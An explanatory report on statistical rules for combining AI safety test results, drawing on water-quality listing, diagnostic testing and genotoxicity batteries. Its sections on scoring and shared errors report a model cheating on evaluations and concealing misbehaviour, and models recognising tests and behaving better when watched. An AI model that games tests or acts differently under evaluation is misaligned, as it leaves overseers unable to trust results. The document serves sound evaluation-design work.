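Suppose a river exceeds the limit exactly 10% of the time, the most the guideline appears to allow. In 10 samples, the chance of no exceedances is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the chance of exactly one is 39%. The chance of two or more, which would put the river on the list, is therefore 26%. With nine samples, a single exceedance is more than 10% of the total, so the chance of listing is 61%.

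Smith and colleagues compared this rule with a binomial test, in which the regulator first chooses the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm, such as 10%. The regulator then sets the number of exceedances required to fail a river, so that a river right at the limit would have no more than that chance of failing. With 9 or 10 samples, the required number is three.

The table shows the errors under each rule. A false alarm means the state lists a river with a true exceedance rate of 10%, and a miss means it doesn't list one with a true rate of 25%.

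| Samples | Rule | Exceedances needed to list | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% rule | 1 | 61% | 7.5% |
| 9 | Binomial test | 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% rule | 2 | 26% | 24% |
| 10 | Binomial test | 3 | 7% | 53% |
| 34 | Binomial test with balanced errors | 6 | 12% | 11% |

With nine samples, the binomial test removes most of the false alarms but misses more than half of the polluted rivers. Reducing both errors requires more data, and it takes 34 samples to bring both close to 10%. Even with 34 samples, the 10% rule would list a river at the limit about 45% of the time.

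For small samples, Smith and colleagues suggest a Bayesian version of the test, which also uses what the regulator already knows from nearby sites or earlier reports. If the regulator starts out thinking that a river is as likely to be polluted as not, the results resemble those of the 10% rule. If it starts out 90% confident that the river is clean, the results are closer to the binomial test's. An AI company could use its experience with earlier models in the same way, although it would have to judge how similar the new model is to them.

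Washington State tried the binomial test and gave it up. According to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Error Analysis for Water Quality Policy 1-11* (2016), the EPA and others supported the change because the test missed too many polluted waters when samples were small, as they often were. People also disagreed about what the 10% meant. The department explains that the EPA meant it to allow for errors in measurement and reporting, not to let a river exceed the limit 10% of the time. On that reading, a river that truly exceeds the limit 10% of the time is polluted, so listing it is not a false alarm.

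Oregon has kept the binomial test but departs from it for small samples. The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's *Draft Assessment Methodology for Oregon’s 2026 Integrated Report* (2025) requires at least two exceedances to list a water for a conventional pollutant if there are 5 to 11 samples, and at least four if there are 12 to 18. A river whose true exceedance rate is exactly at the 10% limit therefore has about a 30% chance of being listed with 11 samples and about a 3% chance with 12. A river with three exceedances in 11 samples would be listed, but it would not be if a twelfth sample were clean.

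The EPA's 2006 guidance let states choose their method. As quoted in Brown and Caldwell's *Use of Binomial Statistics for Assessment* (2024), it recommended that they minimise both kinds of error and state their chosen significance level. AI developers could do the same whenever they set a limit on a failure rate.

The invented agent broke into the practice network in 6 of 20 attempts. If the company's limit was 10%, an agent exactly at the limit would succeed at least 6 times only about 1% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that the agent's true success rate is above the limit. If the limit was 20%, an agent at the limit would succeed at least 6 times about 20% of the time, and the company might want more attempts. These calculations matter only if the company cares how reliably the agent can break in, and not just whether it can.

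It also takes far more data to show that a system is safe than to show that it is unsafe. The Washington Department of Ecology calculates that, if the allowed exceedance rate is 10%, two exceedances in two samples are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a water body is polluted, but it takes at least 29 samples with no exceedances to conclude that it is not.

### How scoring changes the result

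All of these calculations assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Deciding this was the main difficulty in an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

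| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

If a company set its limit at 24 hours, the model would pass under the first method and fail under the other two. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this on long-term trends and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

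How to count attempts in which the model cheated depends on what the company wants to know. If the question is whether the model can do the intended work, cheating shows little. If the question is whether it can find and exploit weaknesses in software, some of the cheating demonstrates that ability. In a behavioural test, cheating is itself a failing result. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice.

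Scores can also depend on the format of the answers. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, five models answered the questions in BBQ, the social bias benchmark, first as multiple choice and then in their own words. Their average score rose from 83% safe to 99.2%, enough to turn a fail into a pass if a company required 90%.

Lenient grading of open answers could explain such a gap, but it should then have produced a similar gap on other benchmarks. When the models answered in their own words, scores fell by 9.2 percentage points on a general knowledge benchmark and by 1 point on a test of factual recall. The format seems to affect some safety tests differently. These results don't establish which BBQ score is closer to the truth, though users mostly don't ask these systems multiple-choice questions.

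Even testers who try to run the same test can get different results. In late 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore gave the same maths benchmark to the same model. The institutes got different scores, which they traced to differences in how their software extracted the answers and in the maximum length they set for the model's replies.

### When several tests share an error

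If three tests each miss 20% of unsafe systems and their errors are statistically independent, fewer than 1% of unsafe systems will pass all three.

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 unsafe systems recognise any test and behave well throughout it, and that the tests err independently on the other 90. Each test still misses 20 systems, so its error rate is unchanged. But about 10 systems now pass all three tests, and more tests of the same sort would never catch them.

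### Recognition of tests

The hidden group in this example may be real. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it, which are easy to confuse.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from each, and scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

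The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores measure what the models can recognise, not how often they do so unprompted. The method also affects the scores. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes did little better than guessing for another, and about 11% of the variation in ratings of the real conversations came from which model wrote the conversation.

How often models mention a test varies widely. *SayDo* (2026) studied AI models controlling simulated robots. In dangerous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of episodes with a single exchange, but in only 6% of those where it acted step by step and saw the results. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations.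 These figures are lower bounds on recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

It is less certain whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and occurred in 19% of episodes, the test would report an unsafe rate of about 36% instead of 39%. That error is small, but it could be larger if the model also recognised tests without saying so. The difference may also have another cause. For example, the more obviously staged tasks may have been easier to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated test, but guessed that it was expected to do the task, and went ahead.

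Experiments that change what the model believes are better evidence of cause. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, all four models refused more harmful requests in all six languages when told outright that they were in a safety test. But an explicit announcement is a much stronger cue than anything in a well-designed test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites mixed results from more direct interventions. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

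Training can also affect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents, because the same methods would probably catch worse ones. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection by the tests rather than become safer.

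Adding more tests of the same kind will not settle whether a model is safe. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it realises it is being tested. Every later result depends on that strategy, so those results together can reveal no more about the model's safety than knowing the strategy would.

### Other shared causes

Tests that look different often use the same automated grader. If that grader treats polite, detailed instructions for a harmful act as harmless, every test that uses it will miss the same systems. A shared grader can also cause shared false alarms. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* found that keyword-based graders mistook long, explanatory refusals for partial compliance, and would have created or reversed five of the study's findings. A separate fault in the software that extracted multiple-choice answers produced a gap of 48 percentage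 points on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, and only manual checking revealed the fault.

A second grader helps if it comes from a different source. *SayDo* used a classifier to identify episodes where a model suspected it was being tested, then repeated the work with a classifier from another model family. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.85 and 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with similar training could still agree because they make the same mistakes, so some human regrading remains necessary.

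Weak elicitation is another shared cause of error. If two teams probe for hacking ability with the same basic software and neither finds it, the second result adds little evidence to the first.

Finally, all the tests may leave out the same situation. The Washington Department of Ecology gives an example from rivers, where dissolved oxygen usually reaches its lowest level in the early morning. A set of 500 measurements taken between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. could show no exceedances even if fish were suffocating before dawn. By the rule of three, those 500 measurements would put the exceedance rate below 0.6%, but only for the hours between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m.

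### Detecting shared errors

The most direct method is to run both tests on the same systems, all with a known fault. Suppose the company builds 50 faulty agents and each test misses 10 of them. If the errors are independent, about 2 agents should pass both tests. If 9 pass both, the tests share most of their errors, and two passes provide little more evidence than one. The same comparison on agents known to be safe would reveal shared false alarms.

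Agreement between tests on ordinary systems is less informative, because nobody knows which results are right. For example, the National Academies' *Waterbody Assessment* reports that chemical and biological tests at more than 2,500 river sites in Ohio agreed in 51.6% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show how often either test was wrong, or how often both were.

When known systems are not available, evaluators can change one part of a test and keep the rest the same. They might have people regrade the answers, have a team with its own tools run the probe, or switch from multiple choice to open answers. If a pass turns into a failure, the changed part was affecting the verdict, and every other test that uses it needs the same check. For the agent's office tasks, the company could vary how realistic the files and messages are and see whether the agent's record stays clean.

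Evaluators need to check separately whether models recognise that they are being tested. The method of Li and colleagues can also rank benchmarks by how easily models identify them as tests, so evaluators could see whether a model behaves better on the more recognisable ones. If they have access to the model's internals, they can try to suppress the signals associated with recognition and repeat the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites experiments in which changing these signals altered how often models complied with harmful requests. Such an intervention may also disturb other things in the model, so a change in behaviour afterwards does not prove that the original pass was false.

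Using real conversations makes tests more realistic but may not remove every clue. Li and colleagues had a different model rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations. Models judging the resulting conversations still rated them differently depending on which model family had originally taken part.

Companies can also look for shared causes of error before running any tests, by listing the model version, grader, software, prompt templates and staff behind each one. Even a basic list would show the invented company whether its hacking probe and its office tasks rely on the same grader. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes recording how independent each piece of evidence is and disclosing failures with a shared cause. Nobody has yet validated the proposal in practice.

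A list cannot include a situation nobody has thought of. The tests in Washington's example could use different instruments, laboratories and staff and still all miss the low oxygen before dawn if everyone worked office hours.

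## Choosing a rule for combining the results

If a company knows how often each of its tests is wrong, it can calculate how often the combined result will be wrong under any rule. The choice of rule makes a large difference. In the example below, the same three tests miss about 2 of every 100 unsafe systems under one rule and 66 under another.

### Four rules and their names

Medical statisticians call the one-failure rule the OR rule, or "believe the positive", because doctors diagnose the disease if any test is positive. They call the all-must-fail rule the AND rule, or "believe the negative", because a single negative test rules out the disease.

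K-of-n rules lie between these two. They count a system as unsafe if it fails at least *k* of *n* tests, so the one-failure rule is the case where *k* = 1 and the all-must-fail rule is the case where *k* = *n*. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a majority rule and a screening rule under which a patient takes the same test *n* times and counts as positive after at least *k* positive results. A weighing rule also takes into account which tests the system fails.

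Education researchers use different names for these rules. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, a paper on how schools identify gifted pupils, calls the OR rule disjunctive or complementary and the AND rule conjunctive. It calls averaging the scores compensatory, since a high score can make up for a low one.

These names can mislead people who apply them to safety. An examiner who requires candidates to pass every paper is using a conjunctive rule, even though one failed paper is enough to fail a candidate. Similarly, a company that flags a system after a single failed test is using a disjunctive rule for flagging systems and a conjunctive rule for clearing them.

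### Three tests of the same claim

Suppose a company has three tests for whether an agent opens files without permission. Their sensitivities are 80%, 70% and 60%, and their false-alarm rates are 10%, 5% and 2%. Assume that the base rate of such agents is 10% and, for now, that the tests' errors are statistically independent.

Under the one-failure rule, the company misses an unsafe agent only if all three tests miss it. The chance of this is 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.024, so the combined sensitivity is 97.6%. The chance that a safe agent passes all three tests is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.838, so the combined false-alarm rate is 16.2%.

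Under the all-must-fail rule, the combined sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.336, or 33.6%, and the combined false-alarm rate is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

For two-of-three, the company adds up the chances of every pattern with at least two failures. For an unsafe agent, these are:

- First and second tests only: 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.224
- First and third only: 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.144
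- Second and third only: 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.084
- All three: 0.336

The total is 0.788, so the sensitivity is 78.8%. The same sum with the false-alarm rates gives a combined false-alarm rate of 0.8%. If all *n* tests had the same sensitivity *s*, the calculation would be shorter. The chance of exactly *j* failures would be C(*n*, *j*) × *s*ʲ × (1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* tests from *n*. The company would add up these chances from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*.

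The table shows what would happen to 1,000 agents, of which 100 are unsafe.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| One-failure | 97.6% | 16.2% | 2 | 146 | 40% |
| Two-of-three | 78.8% | 0.8% | 21 | 7 | 92% |
| All-must-fail | 33.6% | 0.01% | 66 | 0.1 | 99.7% |

The two-of-three rule misses about one more unsafe agent than the first test alone, but it cuts false alarms from 90 to 7. Switching from the two-of-three rule to the one-failure rule catches about 19 more unsafe agents but adds about 139 false alarms, roughly 7 for each additional agent caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

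The rule also affects how much testing the company has to do. Testers can stop at an agent's first failure under the one-failure rule, and at its first pass under the all-must-fail rule. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that stopping at the first pass is risky when the first test has poor sensitivity, because many unsafe cases never reach the second test, however good that test is.

### Weighing the results

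To weigh the results, the company calculates likelihood ratios as before, one for a failure and one for a pass on each test.

| Test | Likelihood ratio if the agent fails | Likelihood ratio if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 | 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22 |
| Second | 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 | 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.32 |
| Third | 0.60 / 0.02 = 30 | 0.40 / 0.98 = 0.41 |

If the errors are independent, the company can multiply the starting odds by all three ratios. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1:9, or 0.111. If only the first test fails, the new odds are 0.111 × 8 × 0.32 × 0.41, or about 0.115. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 10%.

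| Tests that fail | Probability that the agent is unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| First only | 10% |
| Second only | 12% |
| Third only | 19% |
| First and second | 84% |
| First and third | 89% |
| Second and third | 91% |
| All three | 99.7% |

When the agent fails only the first test, the two passes almost exactly cancel the failure, and the company's estimate that the agent is unsafe returns to about 10%, where it started. But the agent is still over 30 times as likely to be unsafe as one that passed all three tests. Someone who says that the passes "outweigh" the failure could be right relative to the starting estimate and still overlook this higher risk.

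A company can also take the natural logarithm of each ratio and add the logarithms instead of multiplying the ratios. The starting score is then −2.2. Failing the third test adds 3.4 points, and passing it subtracts 0.9. A failure is more informative than a pass because this test rarely fails a safe agent but misses many unsafe ones. A plain average of test scores would usually lose this difference.

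Research on exams gives some support to weighing rules. van der Linden and Vos (1996) studied two linked decisions, such as admitting a student to a course and later deciding whether the student has mastered the material. They proved that, under mild conditions, rules for these decisions that also use earlier test scores are always compensatory. Douglas, in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, simulated several sets of exams and found that adding the scores performed well in almost all conditions. The conjunctive and complementary rules often gave opposite results to each other. But these studies concern students with graded scores, and a student has no reason to do worse on purpose.

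### How much each error costs

The company also needs a threshold for deciding whether a probability of, say, 12% is high enough to flag the agent. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is unsafe, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the agent has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if the agent is safe. Not flagging it has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

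*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. Failing any one test is then enough for a flag, because even the weakest single failure gives a 10% probability that the system is unsafe. If a miss costs 5 times as much, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. Failing only the third test is still enough, but failing only the first or only the second is not.

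The simpler rules therefore correspond to particular ranges of cost. For the three tests in the example, the cheapest rules are:

| Cost of a miss, as a multiple of the cost of a false alarm | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1 | Flag only if all three tests fail |
| 0.2 to 4.3 | Flag if any two fail |
| 4.3 to 7.1 | Flag if the third fails, or if both the others do |
| 8.7 to 314 | Flag if any one fails |
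| More than 314 | Flag every agent, even after three passes |

In the narrow gaps between these ranges, the best rule is a mixture of the rules for the ranges on either side. The last row applies if a miss would be so bad that a 0.3% chance of one is too high. The company would then need better tests before it could clear any agent.

These ranges also depend on the base rate. If only 1% of agents were unsafe, a miss would have to be about 96 times as bad as a false alarm before the one-failure rule became the best choice. Two people who agree about the tests and about how bad each error is can therefore disagree about the rule if one thinks unsafe agents are common and the other thinks they are rare.

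No test can supply the cost ratio, so somebody has to choose it. The company bears most of the cost of a delayed release, while other people may bear most of the harm from an unsafe agent. If the company counts only its own losses, it will choose a lower ratio than the public would, and may then conclude that one failed test is not enough to judge the agent unsafe.

The weighing rule also requires more accurate error rates than most companies have. If the third test's false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 2%, an agent that failed only that test would have about a 9% probability of being unsafe, which is below the 16.7% threshold. When 1 of 50 safe agents fails the test, the estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, but the true rate could be from below 0.1% to almost 11%.

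The gain from weighing may also be small. When a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the weighing rule misses about 18 of the 100 unsafe agents and raises 22 false alarms. Together, these errors are as bad as about 110 false alarms, compared with 113 for the two-of-three rule. A company with only rough estimates of the error rates could reasonably prefer to count failures in this case.

### When the tests share errors

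All of these calculations assume that the tests' errors are independent. The first two tests have sensitivities of 80% and 70%, so under this assumption the probability that both miss an unsafe agent is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. The one-failure rule then has a sensitivity of 94%.

The chance that both tests miss an unsafe agent is at most 20%, because the first test misses only 20% of unsafe agents. It reaches 20% when the second test misses every unsafe agent that the first one misses. The one-failure rule then has a sensitivity of 80%, the same as the first test alone.

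*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this in terms of the second test's sensitivity, which rises among patients who tested positive on the first test and falls among those who tested negative. In the extreme case above, the second test catches 87.5% of the unsafe agents that the first caught and none of the others. Its overall sensitivity is still 70%, so evaluating the second test alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

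For values in between, statisticians use the correlation *ρ* between the two tests' results among unsafe agents. The chance that both miss is

(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) + *ρ* × √[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)*s*₂(1 − *s*₂)],

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sensitivities. With the figures above, a correlation of 0.25 raises the chance from 6% to about 11%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 15%.

Shared errors can also help, because the one-failure rule produces fewer false alarms in total when two tests raise them on the same safe agents. For the first two tests, the combined false-alarm rate is 14.5% with independent errors and 10% with complete overlap. Under the all-must-fail rule, the effects are reversed, so positive correlation raises sensitivity among unsafe agents and the false-alarm rate among safe agents.

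*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two limits for a pair of tests that hold however their errors are related. The one-failure rule's false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two tests' false-alarm rates. The all-must-fail rule's sensitivity is at least the sum of the two tests' sensitivities minus 1. This minimum is 50% for the first two tests.

Fanshawe and colleagues use real data from Oxford to show how much correlation can matter. Patients with symptoms twice took a test that detects blood in stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Ten of the patients had cancer and 1,299 did not.

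| Rule: positive on either test | Predicted if errors are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 18.9% | 13.6% |

Each test missed one of the 10 cancers, and it was the same one. With so few cancers, the true sensitivity of the pair could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, so this is weak evidence about misses. The evidence about false alarms is much stronger because it comes from 1,299 patients. Of these, 63 (4.8%) tested positive both times, about five times as many as independent errors would produce, so a doctor who relied on two positive results would raise many more false alarms than expected.

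A weighing rule is also vulnerable, because multiplying the likelihood ratios counts any shared evidence twice. If an agent fails the first two tests and the tests' errors are independent, the odds that it is unsafe rise by a factor of 8 × 14 = 112, which gives a probability of 93%. If the errors overlap completely among both safe and unsafe agents, the odds rise by a factor of only 14, and the probability is 61%.

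The same mistake is possible with passes. Suppose 10 of every 100 unsafe agents recognise any test and pass it, as in the earlier example of a hidden group, while each test's overall sensitivity stays the same. The one-failure rule's sensitivity then falls from 97.6% to about 89%. After three passes, the probability that the agent is unsafe is 1.4% instead of 0.3%.

Running the tests together on systems already known to be safe or unsafe would show how strongly the tests' errors are correlated. If the company can't do this, it can repeat the calculation with low, moderate and high correlations, as Fanshawe and colleagues advise. If the verdict is the same each time, the company doesn't need to know the exact correlation.

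### Adding more tests

Under the one-failure rule, each new test is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, a safe system has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing all ten, so the company will flag about 40% of safe systems.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at or below 5%, the company would require stronger evidence to fail a system on any of its ten tests, so that each test fails only 0.5% of safe systems. This works even if the tests' errors are related, because the overall rate can't exceed the sum of the ten individual rates.

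The correction makes unsafe systems harder to catch. Suppose each test produces a score, the scores of safe and unsafe systems follow bell curves of equal width, and each test catches 70% of unsafe systems at the original limit. When the company moves the limit to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, each test catches about 34% of them.

How much the correction matters depends on what the ten tests cover. If they all look for the same fault and err independently, the company still catches more than 98% of unsafe systems, because it has ten chances to find the fault. If each test looks for a different fault, only one test is designed to catch a system with only one of the faults. The correction, which is meant to protect safe systems, would raise the chance that this test misses the fault from 30% to 66%.

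The company could instead repeat any test that a system fails and count a failure only if the system fails again. With independent errors and the original limits, each test's false-alarm rate would be 0.25% and its sensitivity 49%. All ten tests together would flag about 2.5% of safe systems. Retesting would produce fewer false alarms than the correction and have higher sensitivity, but it requires more testing. It also requires new material, because running the same flawed test again may repeat its error.

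If *k* stays fixed, a *k*-of-*n* rule also flags more safe systems as the number of tests grows. With ten tests that each wrongly fail 5% of safe systems, a rule that requires two failures would flag about 9% of safe systems. The company therefore has to reconsider *k* whenever it adds a test.

More tests can cause a different problem under a weighing rule, because a company might add easy tests to offset a failure. A poor test might fail 10% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, so it would take 49 independent passes to cancel one failure with a ratio of 14. If the company averages its scores instead, it may need far fewer. To guard against this, the company can fix the list of tests and their weights before it sees any results.

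### A set of tests for gene damage

Toxicologists have decades of experience with combining tests. To find out whether a chemical causes genetic damage that could lead to cancer, they usually begin with two or three laboratory tests. The Ames test checks for mutations in bacteria. Two others use mammalian cells, one to check for mutations and the other to check for chromosome damage.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, states in its guidance that no single test can detect every relevant agent. It describes the tests as complementary and ranks none above the others. This supports a one-failure rule, because a chemical that harms chromosomes may have no effect on bacteria.

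*Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* gives the main results of a 2005 study in which Kirkland and colleagues measured how well three such tests worked together on more than 700 chemicals. The tests detected 93% of the chemicals that cause cancer in rodents, but about 80% of the 177 chemicals that do not cause cancer also failed at least one test.

A failure on at least one of the three tests therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.93/0.80, or about 1.2. With a base rate of 10%, such a failure would raise the probability that a chemical causes cancer only to 11%, so the high sensitivity alone would have been very misleading. Three passes would be more informative and would lower the probability to about 4%.

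The figures somewhat overstate the tests' errors, because the tests detect gene damage but the study compared their results with cancer findings. Some chemicals cause cancer without damaging genes, so a pass for one of these is not a laboratory error. A chemical that fails is usually studied in animals rather than banned immediately, so each false alarm does less harm.

Toxicologists first responded by trying to improve the tests, leaving the rule for combining results unchanged. Kirkland, Pfuhler and colleagues (2007) reported that workshop participants considered the rate of irrelevant positive results from mammalian cells unacceptable. The participants recommended lower maximum doses and cells that can repair their DNA normally, so that fewer harmless chemicals would fail.

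*Assessment of the three-test genetic toxicology battery for groundwater metabolites* reports that many regulators of drugs and cosmetics have accepted that three tests are unnecessary, while pesticide rules still require all three. In *The core in vitro test battery*, Kirkland (2025) compares how many harmful chemicals fail at least one test in a set of two with how many do so in a set of three. The set of two consists of the Ames test and a test for chromosome damage, and the set of three adds a test for mutations in mammalian cells.

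| Chemicals | Detected by two tests | Detected by three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 557 that cause cancer in rodents | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| 405 that damage genes in live animals | 78.0% | 79.5% |

The first two tests missed about 148 of the 557 cancer-causing chemicals, and the third test caught 11 of those 148. If the third test could detect half of all cancer-causing chemicals and its errors were independent of the other tests' errors, it should have caught about 74. This suggests that the tests tend to miss the same chemicals. Gaps in the data may explain part of the shortfall. Kirkland notes that most of the missed chemicals were inadequately tested, were only weakly harmful or had unclear results.

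Kirkland then searched several hundred chemicals for any that caused mutations in live animals, passed the Ames test and failed the mammalian mutation test. Five databases listed 26 chemicals with the first two results. After checking 134 references and data sources, Kirkland found only one convincing case, the cancer drug procarbazine, and asked whether a single example could justify a third test. But Kirkland found no mammalian mutation test results for 11 of the 26 chemicals, so the evidence against that test is weaker than it seems.

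Other researchers replaced the one-failure rule with a weighing rule. Luijten, van Benthem and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the standard battery of in vitro genotoxicity tests*, used 309 chemicals with results from all three kinds of test. Their model had the form

ln(odds of damage in live animals) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × Ames + *β*₂ × mutation + *β*₃ × chromosomes,

where each result counts as +1 for a failure and −1 for a pass. The data determine the weights, *β*₁ to *β*₃. Because the model estimates them together, two tests that provide the same information share the weight, which reduces double counting.

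Luijten and colleagues found that the two mammalian tests together gave strong evidence, though they were better at showing that a chemical was harmless than that it was harmful. The Ames test was informative on its own, but adding it to a model that already included both mammalian results made no significant difference.

The mammalian mutation test looks unnecessary in Kirkland's analysis, and the Ames test looks unnecessary in Luijten and colleagues' model. Both can be right, because the value of a test depends on which others the laboratory already has. The analyses also differ in what they measure, since Kirkland counts how many harmful chemicals the tests detect, while Luijten and colleagues predict whether a chemical is harmful or harmless.

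The weighing model still uses a one-failure rule when a chemical has several results of the same kind, so one failure overrules any number of passes. Luijten and colleagues applied the same rule to the animal studies that they treated as the truth. They also assumed a base rate of 50%, so a laboratory that tests mostly harmless chemicals would have to adjust the probabilities. The Ames test is often done first, and this may have affected which chemicals were tested further, but Luijten and colleagues found no sign of a strong bias when they checked.

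### Gates with a weighted score

A company can also combine the one-failure and weighing rules. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends a weighted score for overall quality and mandatory "gates" for anything where failure is never acceptable. A system that fails a gate fails the evaluation, however high its other scores are.

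One example from Badagi and colleagues is a system that answers questions from a company's documents. Its "faithfulness" score measures whether the documents support its answers. Suppose the system scores 95%, 90% and 95% on three other measures and 55% on faithfulness. Its average is about 84%, which would pass a minimum of 80%. A gate that requires 80% for faithfulness would block the system, and Badagi and colleagues agree that a system that fails this gate should not be deployed.

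They add that a single failed run may be noise, so testers should repeat it. They call a result "flaky" if the system passes most runs but occasionally fails, and they don't accept flaky results in production either. The point about noise doesn't apply to capability probes, where one valid success proves the ability.

The guide is practical advice for business software and gives no measured error rates for the combined rule. It leaves the choice of gates to business priorities, but the earlier calculations suggest two more specific reasons to make a test a gate.

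The first is that a failure is such strong evidence that passes on the other tests can't bring the probability below the threshold. In the three-test example, this is true of the third test when a miss counts as 5 times as bad as a false alarm. The best rule under that weighting is to flag the agent if it fails the third test or both of the others, which amounts to a gate on the third test, followed by a score for agents that pass it. This rule catches 82.4% of unsafe agents and flags 2.5% of safe ones.

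The second reason to make a test a gate is that it covers a danger that none of the others cover. A high score for accurate answers is no evidence about whether an agent can break into networks, so it shouldn't offset a failure on a test for that ability, even if that test is only moderately reliable. But failing any one gate is enough to flag a system, so a company that makes gates of ten tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will again flag 40% of safe systems.

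### Matching the rule to the claims

The one-failure rule is easiest to defend when the tests cover separate pathways to harm. A system is unsafe if any one pathway is open, so passing the other tests doesn't make up for a failure. The rule also makes sense for several tests of the same claim if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, which is partly why some water regulators use it. It works badly with many unreliable tests. If most flags are wrong, people may start to ignore them, and the rule will then catch fewer unsafe systems than its sensitivity suggests.

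For tests of the same claim, a weighing rule makes the fullest use of the results if the company has measured the tests' error rates and how much their errors overlap. Without those measurements, a precise probability depends mostly on assumptions. Counting failures is a reasonable substitute when the tests are similar in quality, such as three graders who read the same transcript. It works poorly when one test can detect something the others can't, because their passes will outnumber its failure.

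The all-must-fail rule is useful in fewer cases. When the three example tests all address a single claim, it is the best rule only if a false alarm is more than about ten times as bad as a miss, and few people would accept that weighting for a dangerous AI system. The rule makes more sense when each test covers a different link in the same pathway to harm, because one truly broken link prevents the harm.

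Even then, the tests have to be very sensitive. Suppose all three links in a pathway are open, and the company has one test for each link with a sensitivity of 80%. If the errors are independent, all three tests detect the open links only 51% of the time, and in the other 49% of cases the company wrongly concludes that the pathway is closed.

For the invented agent, the company has a result for only the first step in the misuse pathway, the ability to break in. A missing result does not count as a pass, so the company cannot clear the agent of misuse even under the all-must-fail rule.

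## Water-quality listing, where one failing method can decide

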